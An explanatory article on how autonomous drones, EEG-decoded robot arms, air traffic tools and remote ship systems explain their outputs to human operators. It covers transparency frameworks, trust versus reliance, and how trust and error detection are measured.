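# Explaining the outputs of autonomous systems and neural decoders to human operators in high-stakes work

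## What does an operator do when teamed with an autonomous system or a neural decoder?

An operator is a person who supervises or directs a machine while it is working, or shares control with it, and can accept, correct or stop its outputs. The machine may be an autonomous system, which selects actions or recommendations without step-by-step human commands. Examples include a drone that plans its own route and software that proposes a drug dose. The machine may also contain a neural decoder, a model that maps recorded brain activity to an estimate of what the person intends, such as a word, a goal or a movement. Researchers use the term "human-autonomy team" for one or more people and one or more such systems whose tasks depend on each other.

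An operator teamed with an autonomous system or a neural decoder does less by hand than a pilot or a crane driver and spends more time judging. The operator sets a goal, watches what the machine does with it, and steps in when an output looks wrong, sometimes within seconds. This job differs greatly between drone supervision and brain-controlled robotics.

### One operator, several drones

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, notes that US rules for small civil drones bar one person from piloting more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. Waivers are becoming more common. In September 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed a single pilot at the Las Vegas police to oversee up to four drones at once, and in 2026 it gave similar approvals to the New York Power Authority and 12 more police and sheriff's departments, according to Skydio's *The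 BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drones' manufacturer. These pilots do little steering. When a drone over an emergency runs low on battery, the pilot summons a second one, and software flies the drones to and from the scene. For inspections, the pilot starts up to four pre-programmed flights and supervises their progress.

A proposed FAA rule, Part 108, would make drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight routine. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, explains that the rule would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation, which would employ "flight coordinators" to monitor the aircraft. A coordinator could watch several drones at once but would have only limited controls, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 explained*. The rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December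 Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

Suppose one operator has four drones searching a flooded district for survivors. Each drone carries a video camera and perhaps radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Onboard models use those signals to estimate where the drone is, what is in view and where it will move. Planning software uses the estimates to propose an action, such as leaving the search line to circle a particular roof, and the flight controls carry it out. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists the same stages: perception, localisation, prediction, decision and action. Before launch, the operator can set the search area and its limits. During the flight, the operator can order a drone to hold or come home and, if the software waits for consent, can refuse a proposed action. The operator can't check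 the estimates unless the display shows them.

Designers choose where in this chain the human decision falls. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes Ukrainian drones running a system called Pasika, which fly themselves to an area and orbit there until the operator orders them to strike targets the operator has identified. In a system from another Ukrainian firm, Swarmer, the operator finds a target with a scout drone and two bombers then engage it automatically. The Swarmer operator's last described decision is the choice of target, which comes earlier than the Pasika operator's order to strike, so there are fewer chances to notice a mistake in that choice.

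The number of machines per person is also rising. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the US Department of War announced progress in November 2026 on software that lets one operator task, manage and understand a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. In field studies for an earlier Pentagon research programme, one person could supervise 100 robots, but that person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold, according to *GURU*. An operator with that workload has time only to glance at each proposal.

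### A robotic arm moved by EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, but the signal is weak and noisy. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which four people used EEG to direct a robotic arm over a table. Three had no impairment, and the fourth had a spinal cord injury and could not move his legs.

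The paralysed participant tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or stayed still, and these four behaviours stood for left, right, up and down. A neural network trained to tell them apart passed its internal features to a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating a running estimate from noisy measurements. The filter's output set the velocity of the robot's hand in two dimensions. A camera and an object-detection model located four coloured blocks and the four crosses where they belonged. When the hand came within 2.54 cm of a block, the arm picked it up with no further command, and it put the block down when the hand was near a cross. The researchers call this camera-guided software a copilot. This is an example of shared autonomy, in which a person's input and a system's own action combine to control the machine.

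The user could intervene by steering away before the hand came within range, or by putting a wrong block back afterwards. The design had no step that named the chosen block and waited for the user to confirm it. A few fixed limits gave some protection. The supplement to the published version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), lists a boundary that the hand could not leave and a five-second pause after each pick or place.

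The chance to undo a mistake seems to have mattered a great deal. In one task, any wrong pick or placement made the whole trial a failure. The paralysed participant succeeded in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. In a longer task, he moved four blocks in a set order and could correct errors along the way. 93% of the blocks ended up in the right place, and the median time was about six and a half minutes. The tasks also differed in other ways, including a time limit on the shorter one, so the gap does not measure the value of correction alone.

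The study provides thin evidence about patients. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), pointed out that it had only one patient and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. According to the supplement, two other people with paraplegia tried the system for a day, but their attempted leg movements did not produce signals the decoder could use well.

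Other brain-controlled robot arms use designs that produce a discrete object or command, which someone could, in principle, inspect before the robot moves. This is easier to read than a stream of velocities. Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, had 18 healthy people choose an object by looking at it. An overlay then showed the available action, "Place" or "Use", which they triggered by imagining a movement. In *Robotic Grasping and Placement Controlled by EEG-Based Hybrid Visual and Motor Imagery* (2026), one decoder identifies the object and another the destination before the robot acts. Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, map four imagined movements to the commands grasp, release, move and rotate. Their software, GUARDIAN,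 logs the path from signal to intent to plan to action and halts before execution if a check fails. They tested it on recorded EEG, without a live user.

### Who can check what

The user of the arm is the only person who knows the goal for certain, but does not know what the system decoded. If the hand drifts towards the red block when the user wants the blue one, the network may have decoded the attempted movement incorrectly, the filter may have acquired a bias, or the camera software may have put the block in the wrong place. The user cannot tell these errors apart by watching the arm. On four of the paralysed participant's seven sequences, the arm took a block only if that block also ranked highest on a score based on its distance and the direction of the decoded movement. Under that rule, the arm once passed over the correct block and picked up a wrong one. *Brain–computer interface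 control with artificial intelligence copilots* attributes the mistake to this setup, but a user could easily have blamed the decoder or his own effort, and tried harder at something that was already working.

A carer at the bedside, or a supervisor watching by video, has the opposite problem. The carer can see the arm reach for a cup and judge whether the cup is too hot or the arm is about to hit the user's face, but cannot see whether the user wanted the cup. A safety program has much the same limitation. GUARDIAN's logical checks cover whether objects are within reach, whether the arm's configuration is safe and whether one action may follow another, so a safe grasp of the wrong object would pass all of them.

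Experiments tend to hide this gap because the experimenter assigns the goal. When the screen tells a participant to move the blue block to the pink cross, everyone in the room can count the errors. At home, only the user knows the goal, and some users cannot easily speak. The participant in Los Angeles could have objected aloud, but a person with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, might have to object through the same decoder that made the mistake.

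The drone operator knows which streets to search, which buildings crews have already cleared, and what the incident commander wants. This is enough to reject a proposal that sends a drone to the wrong street, but not to tell whether the shape on the roof is a person or a warm water tank, because the evidence is in sensor data that the software has already merged into a single label. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with drone swarms, describes interpretation as the core of the operator's job, which requires combining video, radar, lidar and model predictions into one picture under time pressure. Showing the raw image beside the label would help an operator with one drone, but an operator with four must also decide which image to look at.

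The arm's user doesn't know the decoded goal, the carer doesn't know the intention, and the drone operator doesn't have the evidence, so a display that helps one of them may be useless to the others.

### Explaining, trusting and catching errors

Transparency is information, usually shown while the system works, about what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. An explanation describes why the system produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. In the flood search, a line on the map reading "drone 3: circling roof, six minutes of battery" is transparency. A description of which features of the thermal image led the model to report a person is an explanation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report, distinguishes the two by timing, with transparency supporting understanding in the moment and explanations mostly covering what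 has already happened. Busy people can hardly absorb a long explanation, so the committee expects operators in fast-moving work to decide mainly from the live display and to use explanations to understand the system better next time. The distinction is not sharp. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley makes a similar one in her slides *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019), but still includes "why is it doing that?" among the things an operator needs to understand.

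An explainable interface is the display, sound or dialogue through which explanations reach the operator. Kong and colleagues distinguish it from the explanations themselves and from model explainability, which is how far people can interpret a model's workings, directly or with added tools. The distinction matters in practice because a method may correctly identify the pixels behind a "person" label and still not help an operator who has to open a menu to see the result.

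Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help achieve a goal under uncertainty. Reliance is the operator's behaviour in following the output or overriding it. Trust and reliance can easily differ. For example, the paralysed participant completed no trial of the shorter task without the copilot, so he had reason to rely on it whether or not he trusted it. Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows correct outputs and overrides wrong ones. Following wrong outputs is overreliance.

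Error detection is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones before they take effect, and neither trust nor a good overall score guarantees it. If the drones make 100 proposals and five are wrong, an operator who accepts them all makes 95 correct decisions but catches no errors. A warier operator who rejects the five wrong proposals and five good ones also makes 95 correct decisions. If each wrong proposal would send a drone into a power line, the second operator prevents five collisions that the first would allow.

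Explanations can change how much operators trust a system without affecting how well they detect its errors. The National Academies committee uses a model by John Lee and Katrina See to show how this happens. People may trust a system because it makes them feel safe, because it sounds like a competent colleague, or because they have followed its reasoning. Only the last depends on whether the reasoning is sound, and it takes the most time. The committee cites studies in which explanations raised trust without giving people meaningful new information, which creates a risk of overreliance.

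### From misuse and disuse to explainable AI

These worries predate the 2010s boom in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had already named two failures. Misuse is depending on automation that should be overridden, and disuse is ignoring automation that would have helped. They also described operators who lose track of a process because a machine is running it. Early AI programs seemed to offer a remedy. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could justify its advice by printing the chain of rules behind it. This improved both trust and insight, according to the National Academies committee, but a trace of rules often gave people more detail than they wanted, in a form that didn't match how they reasoned.

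Deep learning then produced systems that don't follow written rules. In 2015 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, drew up a programme called Explainable AI, which treated the model and the interface that explains it as separate stages. Endsley listed three reasons why explaining these systems is harder than explaining those of around 1990: learning systems have no rules to print, they may change weekly or even daily, and people use them for real-time control, which leaves little time to assess anything.

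### What makes a setting high-stakes

The stakes for an operator depend on how much harm an error can do, how hard that harm is to reverse, and how little time there is to correct the error. An operator can put a misplaced block back on the table but cannot undo a spilled kettle or a strike on the wrong house. Kim and Parker Jones note that assistive hardware can injure its user if it activates unexpectedly or shuts down late. In the paralysed participant's early sequences, the robot's hand moved at up to 4 cm per second. At that speed it covers 10 cm in two and a half seconds, and in that time the user has to notice the error and produce a brain signal that the decoder reads correctly.

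The third condition is that errors are too rare to learn from. If drone software misjudges one flight in a thousand, a pilot who supervises four flights a day will meet about one error in 250 working days. That is too little practice to learn what an error looks like, and after months of good outputs the pilot gets used to accepting them. EEG arms do not yet meet this condition. The decoders that Kim and Parker Jones tested were right only 27% to 46% of the time on later recordings, where guessing would give 25%, so their users would see mistakes constantly. Better decoding would make the arm far more useful, but its user would then be more like the drone pilot, meeting an error only after a long run of correct movements.

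## What does the operator need to be told, and when?

An operator who sees one wrong proposal a year has to recognise it from what the display shows at that moment. Researchers have proposed several lists of what it should show. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the US Army Research Laboratory's Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model as one of the two most cited.

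### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) takes the structure of its SAT model from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. The model has a matching level of information about the machine for each step. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including constraints such as terrain or fuel. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

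For the operator with four drones over a flooded district, the messages might read:

- **Level 1:** "Drone 3 is searching Mill Lane for survivors. It proposes to leave its search line and circle the roof of number 14."
- **Level 2:** "Thermal camera shows a warm shape the size of a person. Drone 2 is closer but has no thermal camera."
- **Level 3:** "Circling will take 3 minutes and leave enough battery to fly home. The last two streets will go unsearched. About 6 in 10 such detours have found a person."

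The first message is enough for the operator to reject a detour to a building that crews have already cleared. The second lets the operator check the drone's reason against other knowledge. If a crew left a heater running on that roof, for example, the warm shape has a harmless cause that the drone cannot detect. The third tells the operator that the detour would leave two streets unsearched, and the operator may decide that the detour is not worth it.

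Unlike Endsley's three steps, the SAT levels need not build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough, without the reasoning. The drone operator would then see the detour, its drawbacks and its odds, but nothing about the warm shape. This saves a few seconds of reading but removes the information the operator could have compared with the crews' reports. It therefore probably works better for deciding whether the detour is worthwhile than for deciding whether the software has made a mistake.

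Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to make operators trust a system more. Trust ought to fall if the display reveals that the system is unreliable. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a later set of slides (Chen, 2021), warns that projections may instead lead people to trust an unreliable system too much. A forecast such as "3 minutes, enough battery" may make the system seem competent even when the warm shape is a water tank.

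### Limits, doubts and teammates

Endsley's 2019 slides present what an operator needs to understand as a set of questions. Much like the SAT model, they cover what the system is doing, why, and what it will do in the near future. They also cover what the system does not know about the situation, and whether it can handle present and upcoming conditions "or do I need to intervene?" Chen and colleagues mention limitations too, under level 3, but Endsley ties them directly to a decision. In the flood search, such a message might read "Gusts close to drone 3's limit. Recall it if they pass 45 km/h."

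A table in the 2022 National Academies report compares seven frameworks, including the SAT model and Endsley's requirements, and sorts their contents by level of situation awareness. Most of the frameworks include the system's current state, and they broadly agree on including its goals, plans and progress. Reasons and predictions also recur. The frameworks are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues built the SAT model partly on Endsley's theory and on Lee and See's account of trust, which both have their own columns in the table. The committee also found that experiments had varied widely in the information they displayed, and it called for research on which items are most valuable in real time, so the table is best read as a list of candidate items.

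The frameworks differ most usefully over uncertainty. The SAT model attaches it mainly to predictions. The National Academies committee uses a scheme by Endsley and Debra Jones that finds uncertainty at four points, and each could affect the detour to Mill Lane:

- The data may be poor, for example because rain has blurred the thermal image.
- The software may have misunderstood good data and labelled a water tank as a person.
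- The projection may be off because the wind will slow the drone.
- The decision itself may not bring the desired result, since a survivor could be on the roof but out of the drone's view.

The single figure of 6 in 10 merges all of these, so the operator can do little except accept or refuse. An operator who knew the image was blurred could order a second pass, and one who knew the label was doubtful could look at the picture themselves.

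A system's limits are harder to explain to the operator because, as the National Academies committee points out, a system may be close to its limits without being able to detect it. Software trained on dry streets, for example, might label floating debris with high confidence. It would then give the operator no live warning, so the warning has to come from people who know how the software was built and tested.

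The committee's table also includes the team: who is responsible for which task, what each member plans to do, and how one member's work affects the others. In her talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley similarly distinguishes awareness of the task, the AI system and the teamwork. For the drone operator, team information might be "Drone 4 takes over drone 3's last two streets. Two proposals are waiting for you." The original SAT model included little team information. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) added it in a revision, along with information that flows from the person to the machine. In one of the paper's examples, a plan takes account of three constraints, but the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. If the system displays its reasoning, the operator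 can tell it to ignore that constraint. Otherwise the operator may never notice that the plan is worse than it could be.

### The question behind the explanation

Frameworks sort information by type, but operators usually want one particular piece of information. The table below lists six common questions and the form of answer that suits each, with examples from the flood search.

| Operator's question | Form of answer | What the drone operator might read |
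|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Status | "Drone 3 circling 14 Mill Lane, 2 minutes left" |
| Why this and not that? | Contrast, or the rule that decided it | "Drone 2 is closer but has no thermal camera" |
| What will it do next? | Projected action, backed in training by examples | "Returns to search line at 14:20" |
| How sure is it? | Confidence | "6 in 10 such detours found a person" |
| What data did it use? | Source and age | "Thermal image, 40 seconds old" |
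| What would change its recommendation? | Condition or threshold | "Goes home instead if battery falls below 25%" |

An operator who asks why drone 3 is going usually wants to know why it was chosen over drone 2, which is closer. A contrastive explanation gives only the difference between the two, and it may not need words. Chen and colleagues describe a map, proposed by Kilgore and Voshell, that shows vehicles with larger icons the sooner they could arrive and uses each icon's opacity to show how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. The operator can then see at a glance that the nearest vehicle, which has the largest icon, lacks the right equipment.

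Citing a rule is a good explanation when the decision was actually based on that rule. Barber and colleagues work on a US Air Force system that proposes ways to stop small hostile drones. The existing version doesn't explain why an action is unavailable. It can also act on its own in some conditions, which confuses operators who don't know what those conditions are. The planned redesign would list which actions are allowed against each drone, name the rule of engagement behind each permission or ban, and forecast how the permissions will change as the drone moves. These three kinds of information correspond to SAT levels 1, 2 and 3. When a neural network labels something a "person", a neat rule written afterwards could mislead the operator about how the network produced the label.

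Examples are a good way to show operators how the system tends to fail, which they rarely have time to ask about in flight. An operator would learn more about the software's errors with water tanks from twenty mislabelled thermal images than from a sentence. The images take minutes to study, so they belong in training.

Researchers have not settled on the best way to express confidence. Chen and colleagues reviewed the research and advised designers to consider ranges and graphics instead of bare probabilities. A change from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Frequencies such as "6 in 10" improved people's reasoning in some studies but made no difference in others. Bass and colleagues studied automated air traffic control and found that colours and symbols showing the noise in an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than a single probability. Adding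 the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues also recommend describing military outcomes by the chance of success, because people take bigger risks when the same odds are presented as losses. That advice applies to choosing between plans. An operator who is looking for wrong labels may need the failure rate, which in this case is that 4 in 10 such detours found nobody.

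Details about data can mislead if the operator has to guess what they mean. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a convoy simulation in which a planning program recommended route changes. In one experiment, messages that gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, helped, but adding the age of the report, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", removed the benefit. The researchers suspected that the added time was ambiguous, because it could mean that the fog was an hour old, an hour away or likely to last an hour. "Fog reported 1 hour ago, may have cleared" would be longer but clearer.

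The last question in the table gets the least attention, and the National Academies table has no row for it. It may be the most useful question for catching mistakes, because an operator can check a threshold against the instruments. Chen and colleagues come close to answering it with another idea from Kilgore and Voshell, a grid of coloured blocks that represents a vehicle's fuel. When the operator considers a new plan, its blocks appear in the grid and change colour if the plan would take the fuel below the refuelling line, so the operator can see which change would make the plan unacceptable before choosing it.

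### Before, during and after the mission

Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, has challenged the assumption that operators should see transparency information on screen during the mission. Organisations bring in autonomous systems largely because people have too much to do or cannot react fast enough. Reading about the system's reasoning during use can add back the work that autonomy was meant to remove, when the operator has the least attention to spare. An operator with enough time to follow the reasoning would often have less need of the system.

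The sample messages for Mill Lane total about 70 words, which take roughly 18 seconds to read at four words a second. If each of the four drones made one proposal a minute, the operator would need more than a minute to read the messages for every minute of flight, before looking at any images. Experiments on whether transparency raises workload in practice have given mixed results.

Miller proposes moving much of the explaining to before and after the mission. Barber and colleagues have developed the idea into a cycle for their counter-drone operators, with training followed by repeated rounds of briefing, mission and debriefing. They add that an overloaded operator decides badly and learns little about how the system works, so experience alone won't provide that understanding.

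In the flood search, the operator's training would cover what the drones are for, how they choose where to go and how their software tends to fail. The briefing would give that day's search plan, the battery rules and the conditions the software handles badly, such as rain on the thermal camera. After the flight, a replay would show why drone 3 left its search line and what was on the roof. An operator who had assumed the drone recognised a human outline might learn that it had reacted mainly to heat, and would check the next warm roof more carefully.

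Others, including Endsley and the US Air Force, argue that learning systems make live information more important, because what operators learned in training soon goes out of date. The National Academies committee leaves the disagreement open and recommends finding out which information works best at which time for each kind of operation. It also suggests research into quick ways of telling people how a system's behaviour has changed. A briefing could tell operators about an update installed overnight, such as "Since yesterday, the software also flags shapes partly under water", but not about changes that happen during the flight.

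The two positions are more compatible than they seem. A briefing can cover rules and known weaknesses, which usually stay the same throughout a mission. Drone 3's current position, what it has just detected and changes in the wind have to be reported during the mission. At the moment of action, the operator then needs only a short message with the proposal, the time it will take and anything that differs from the briefing: "Drone 3: circle roof, 3 min. Rain on thermal camera." Whether the drone should wait for an answer is a separate design choice.

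Even a message as short as "Rain on thermal camera" means little to an operator who hasn't learned that rain makes water tanks look like people. Barber and colleagues expect operators to need less on the screen as they build up such knowledge, until only critical clarifications remain. The operator would then depend on the software to identify when a clarification is critical, which is risky because software that has misclassified a tank as a person with high confidence will not flag the case as unusual.

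Information on request has a similar weakness. It costs nothing until the operator opens it, but the operator has to suspect something first.

### Control towers and remote ships

Air traffic controllers in a tower already have a mental picture of the traffic, and they need to know quickly where the software's picture differs from theirs. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe an assistant for the single-runway airport at Alicante in Spain. One model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land. An optimisation program then finds the order of landings and take-offs that uses the runway for the least total time. The controller's screen shows each aircraft's place in that order as a magenta number.

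To decide how much explanation to offer, the designers used Construal Level Theory, a psychological theory about distance and detail. It holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms, such as overall goals, and about near ones in concrete detail. McDermott and Folds had earlier used the theory to divide military information into six layers, from a summary that takes about 10 seconds to absorb to a complete record that takes more than an hour. The Alicante team adapted these layers, shortened the reading times and dropped layers that controllers did not need. Four remained:

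| Level | Content | When | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before or during operations | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | Place in the sequence and main reason for a change | During operations | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | Steps and data behind the change | During operations | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Log of all changes in the session | Afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

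Controllers see the second level by hovering over an aircraft's number and the third by clicking on it. In busy periods they can stop at the second, and supervisors can use the log for reviews and training.

The Alicante design is only loosely linked to the theory. According to the theory, people think about near events in detail, yet the design gives controllers the least detail when the aircraft are closest and the most when the shift is over. The reading times seem to support the design more than psychological distance does, and a designer could use them without knowing the theory.

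The second-level messages show how hard it is to fit a reason into ten seconds. The message for each aircraft is "Expected time to use the runway", followed by a time. Controllers routinely estimate such times themselves, so they can compare the software's figure with their own. When two aircraft swap places, the sample messages give the new times and order but not the cause, such as an arriving aircraft changing speed or a departing one starting its engines. To find the cause, a controller has to open the third level and may spend up to a minute there. Venditti and colleagues report only early sessions with simple prototypes, and they had scheduled a test of a realistic version for the end of 2025. The design is a reasoned proposal about how much detail to give, but there is no evidence yet that it helps controllers catch bad sequences.

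People who supervise ships remotely can differ in what they know when they have to make a decision. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which covers 100 studies, distinguishes remote control from remote supervision. In remote control, an operator on shore steers the vessel in real time and mainly needs accurate, prompt information about its surroundings. In remote supervision, the ship navigates itself and the operator steps in only when necessary. Some supervisors follow the incoming information and decide for themselves whether to take over, while others stay on standby until the system calls them.

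Unlike a tower controller who has been watching the traffic all along, a standby operator needs to be told what has happened in the last few minutes as well as what is happening now. The SAT levels deal mostly with the present and the future, so a display that followed them closely could leave out the history that matters most at a handover. According to the review, operators' unsafe actions are concentrated at handovers and in emergencies.

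A ship's actions are easier to explain because international collision rules already set out how vessels should behave when they meet. Zhang and colleagues describe applying these rules by assessing the situation, deciding which rule applies, and then acting. They recommend displays that trace the system's action back to the rule and show how close another vessel will come, and when. A handover message could follow the same order: "Vessel crossing from starboard for 6 minutes. Rule 15: we give way. Turning right now. Closest approach 0.8 nautical miles in 9 minutes." The operator can check each step separately. If the system has mistaken the other vessel's heading, the first sentence won't match the radar, and the steps based on it are no longer justified.

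People who certify or investigate a system may have weeks and will want complete records, which would be useless to an operator with ten seconds. Chen lists this difference between the needs of users and evaluators among the open problems for transparent interfaces.

### Explanations that adapt to the operator

An operator may have time to read a paragraph at one moment and only three words a few minutes later, so some researchers want the amount of explanation to change with the operator's state. Either the operator or the system makes the change.

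Barber and colleagues would let operators turn the amount of transparency information up or down in each phase of their cycle. Operators could then match the amount to how busy they feel. The researchers acknowledge, though, that this control may worsen misplaced trust. An operator who already trusts the system too much is likely to turn the explanations down and then see even less that could correct the mistake. Their paper sets out a plan for testing the approach but reports no results.

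*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that would adjust the timing, length and style of its explanations to the operator's state. Sensors would record the operator's brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements, and a model would use these to estimate workload, stress, emotion and finally trust. Under high workload, the system would give short summaries, and under stress it would offer calm explanations early. For an operator new to the task, it would simplify the content and emphasize how it relates to the goal.

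One of these rules is bad for error detection. When the AI is performing poorly, the framework recommends corrective or reassuring explanations to recover trust, along with confidence indicators that reinforce its competence. If drone 3 has just made two false detours, the operator's trust should fall, but reassurance would raise it. The measurements are also hard to interpret. A racing heart may mean that the operator doubts the drone's proposal, or only that there are people on roofs and the water is rising. The framework is conceptual, and the paper describes no experiment with it. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar combination of operator monitoring and explanation for ships, which is also untested.

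Experiments support the weaker claim that people differ in how they use explanations. In the second convoy experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, participants who rated themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others when the messages included reasons. When the messages gave no reasons, the two groups did not differ in complacent behaviour. Fernando and colleagues cite work by Paleja and colleagues in which adjusting the level of detail helped novices under load but could frustrate experts. Chen reports that participants from Taiwan were more inclined than those from the United States and Turkey to accept recommendations from a system that gave no explanations. These findings are a reason to adjust training and default settings for different groups, but they do not show that software can detect a person's state from moment to moment and choose a better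 explanation.

The helicopter agent that Roth and colleagues described in 2020, which Chen lists among research based on the SAT model, adapts to the crew's workload in order to manage it. Deciding when a pilot needs help is a different task from deciding which facts to hide from a busy pilot. Endsley's goals for a transparent interface include persistence, meaning that the interface should present information continuously. An operator used to finding the battery level in one corner of the screen would lose time if the software removed it during a stressful minute, and might not notice that it was gone.

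## How are explainable interfaces tested for trust and error detection?

Suppose the drone operator gets a display that adds a reason to each proposed detour. After a day of simulated flights, the operator trusts the drones more, accepts more of their proposals and feels less tired. The display may have made sound proposals easy to recognise, or the operator may have stopped checking. To tell which happened, researchers need to know which proposals were wrong and what the operator did with each one, but many common measures don't record this.

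### Trust questionnaires

Jian and colleagues published the most widely cited trust questionnaire in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the questionnaire works for modern AI by giving 270 people short written scenarios about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app. Trust ratings were clearly lower when the AI in the scenario had performed badly. A statistical model that included the ratings explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated intention to use the AI. Participants did not use a real system, so the study does not show whether the ratings also track behaviour.

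How much people say they rely on an AI system can differ widely from how much they actually rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the system's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Combining trust and distrust into one score also causes problems. Five of Jian's 12 statements measure distrust, and researchers often reverse those answers and average them with the rest. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) found that two factors, trust and distrust, fit the answers much better than one. An operator might be confident in the drones' navigation but suspicious of their labels, and a single average would not show either opinion.

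Twelve statements are also too many to rate in flight, so people usually fill in the questionnaire at the end, when memory and the day's results affect their answers. McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version for repeated use. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed 30 measures and found that researchers most often wrote their own questions and frequently used only one, which makes studies hard to compare.

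Even a better questionnaire would have no correct score, because an average of 5.5 out of 7 is too high for a poor system and too low for an excellent one. Schaefer's scale partly avoids this by asking what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. An operator who says the drones are right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, clearly trusts them too much. But an operator who correctly answers 90% may still not know which proposals are wrong.

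### What operators do

Software can log every acceptance and override without interrupting anyone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two common summaries. The agreement fraction is the share of a person's final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. Neither accounts for whether the system was right.

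The logs also don't show why an operator acted. An operator who lets drone 3 continue may have checked its proposal, or may have been busy with drone 1 and never seen it. Kohn and colleagues warn that people under heavy workload may rely on a system they distrust because they have no attention left for anything else. Response times are also ambiguous, since an expert and an inattentive operator may both accept within a second.

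A record of what the operator checked is more useful, because an operator who opened the thermal image before accepting a detour at least had a chance to notice the water tank. But checking is an imperfect sign of distrust. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that people check more when they have too little to do.

### Awareness, workload and prediction

Situation-awareness probes test what the operator knows. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments and ask questions such as "Which drone has the least battery?" or "Which streets will be unsearched at 14:20?" They compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the display visible. The operator answers one question at a time, when ready, and researchers record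 accuracy and delay.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) summarised 14 systematic reviews of such methods. In 152 studies where theory predicted a difference in awareness between conditions, SAGAT detected one 85.5% of the time. The figure rose to 94% for the 64 studies that followed the method properly, and it was 64% for SPAM. These rates may overstate how well both techniques detect differences, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find the difference they predicted. SPAM worsened performance or workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found that SAGAT did so. However, SAGAT requires freezing the action, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

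Operators can also rate their own awareness, which is quick and easy. Most studies found no significant correlation between the leading self-rating scale and the probes, possibly because the ratings reflect people's confidence in their awareness. This makes self-ratings a poor choice for testing explanations, which can make people feel well informed even when they aren't.

Probe questions have to ask for more than the text on the screen. If the display reads "Returns to search line at 14:20", asking when the drone will return only tests whether the operator read it. To test whether the operator can use the information, a probe could ask what else might have produced the warm shape. Even a perfect score does not guarantee a correct override, because the operator might understand the situation and still run out of time.

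Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and other aspects of a task after finishing it. It can show that an explanation takes more effort than operators can spare. A lower score is harder to interpret, because checking may have become easier or the operator may have stopped checking.

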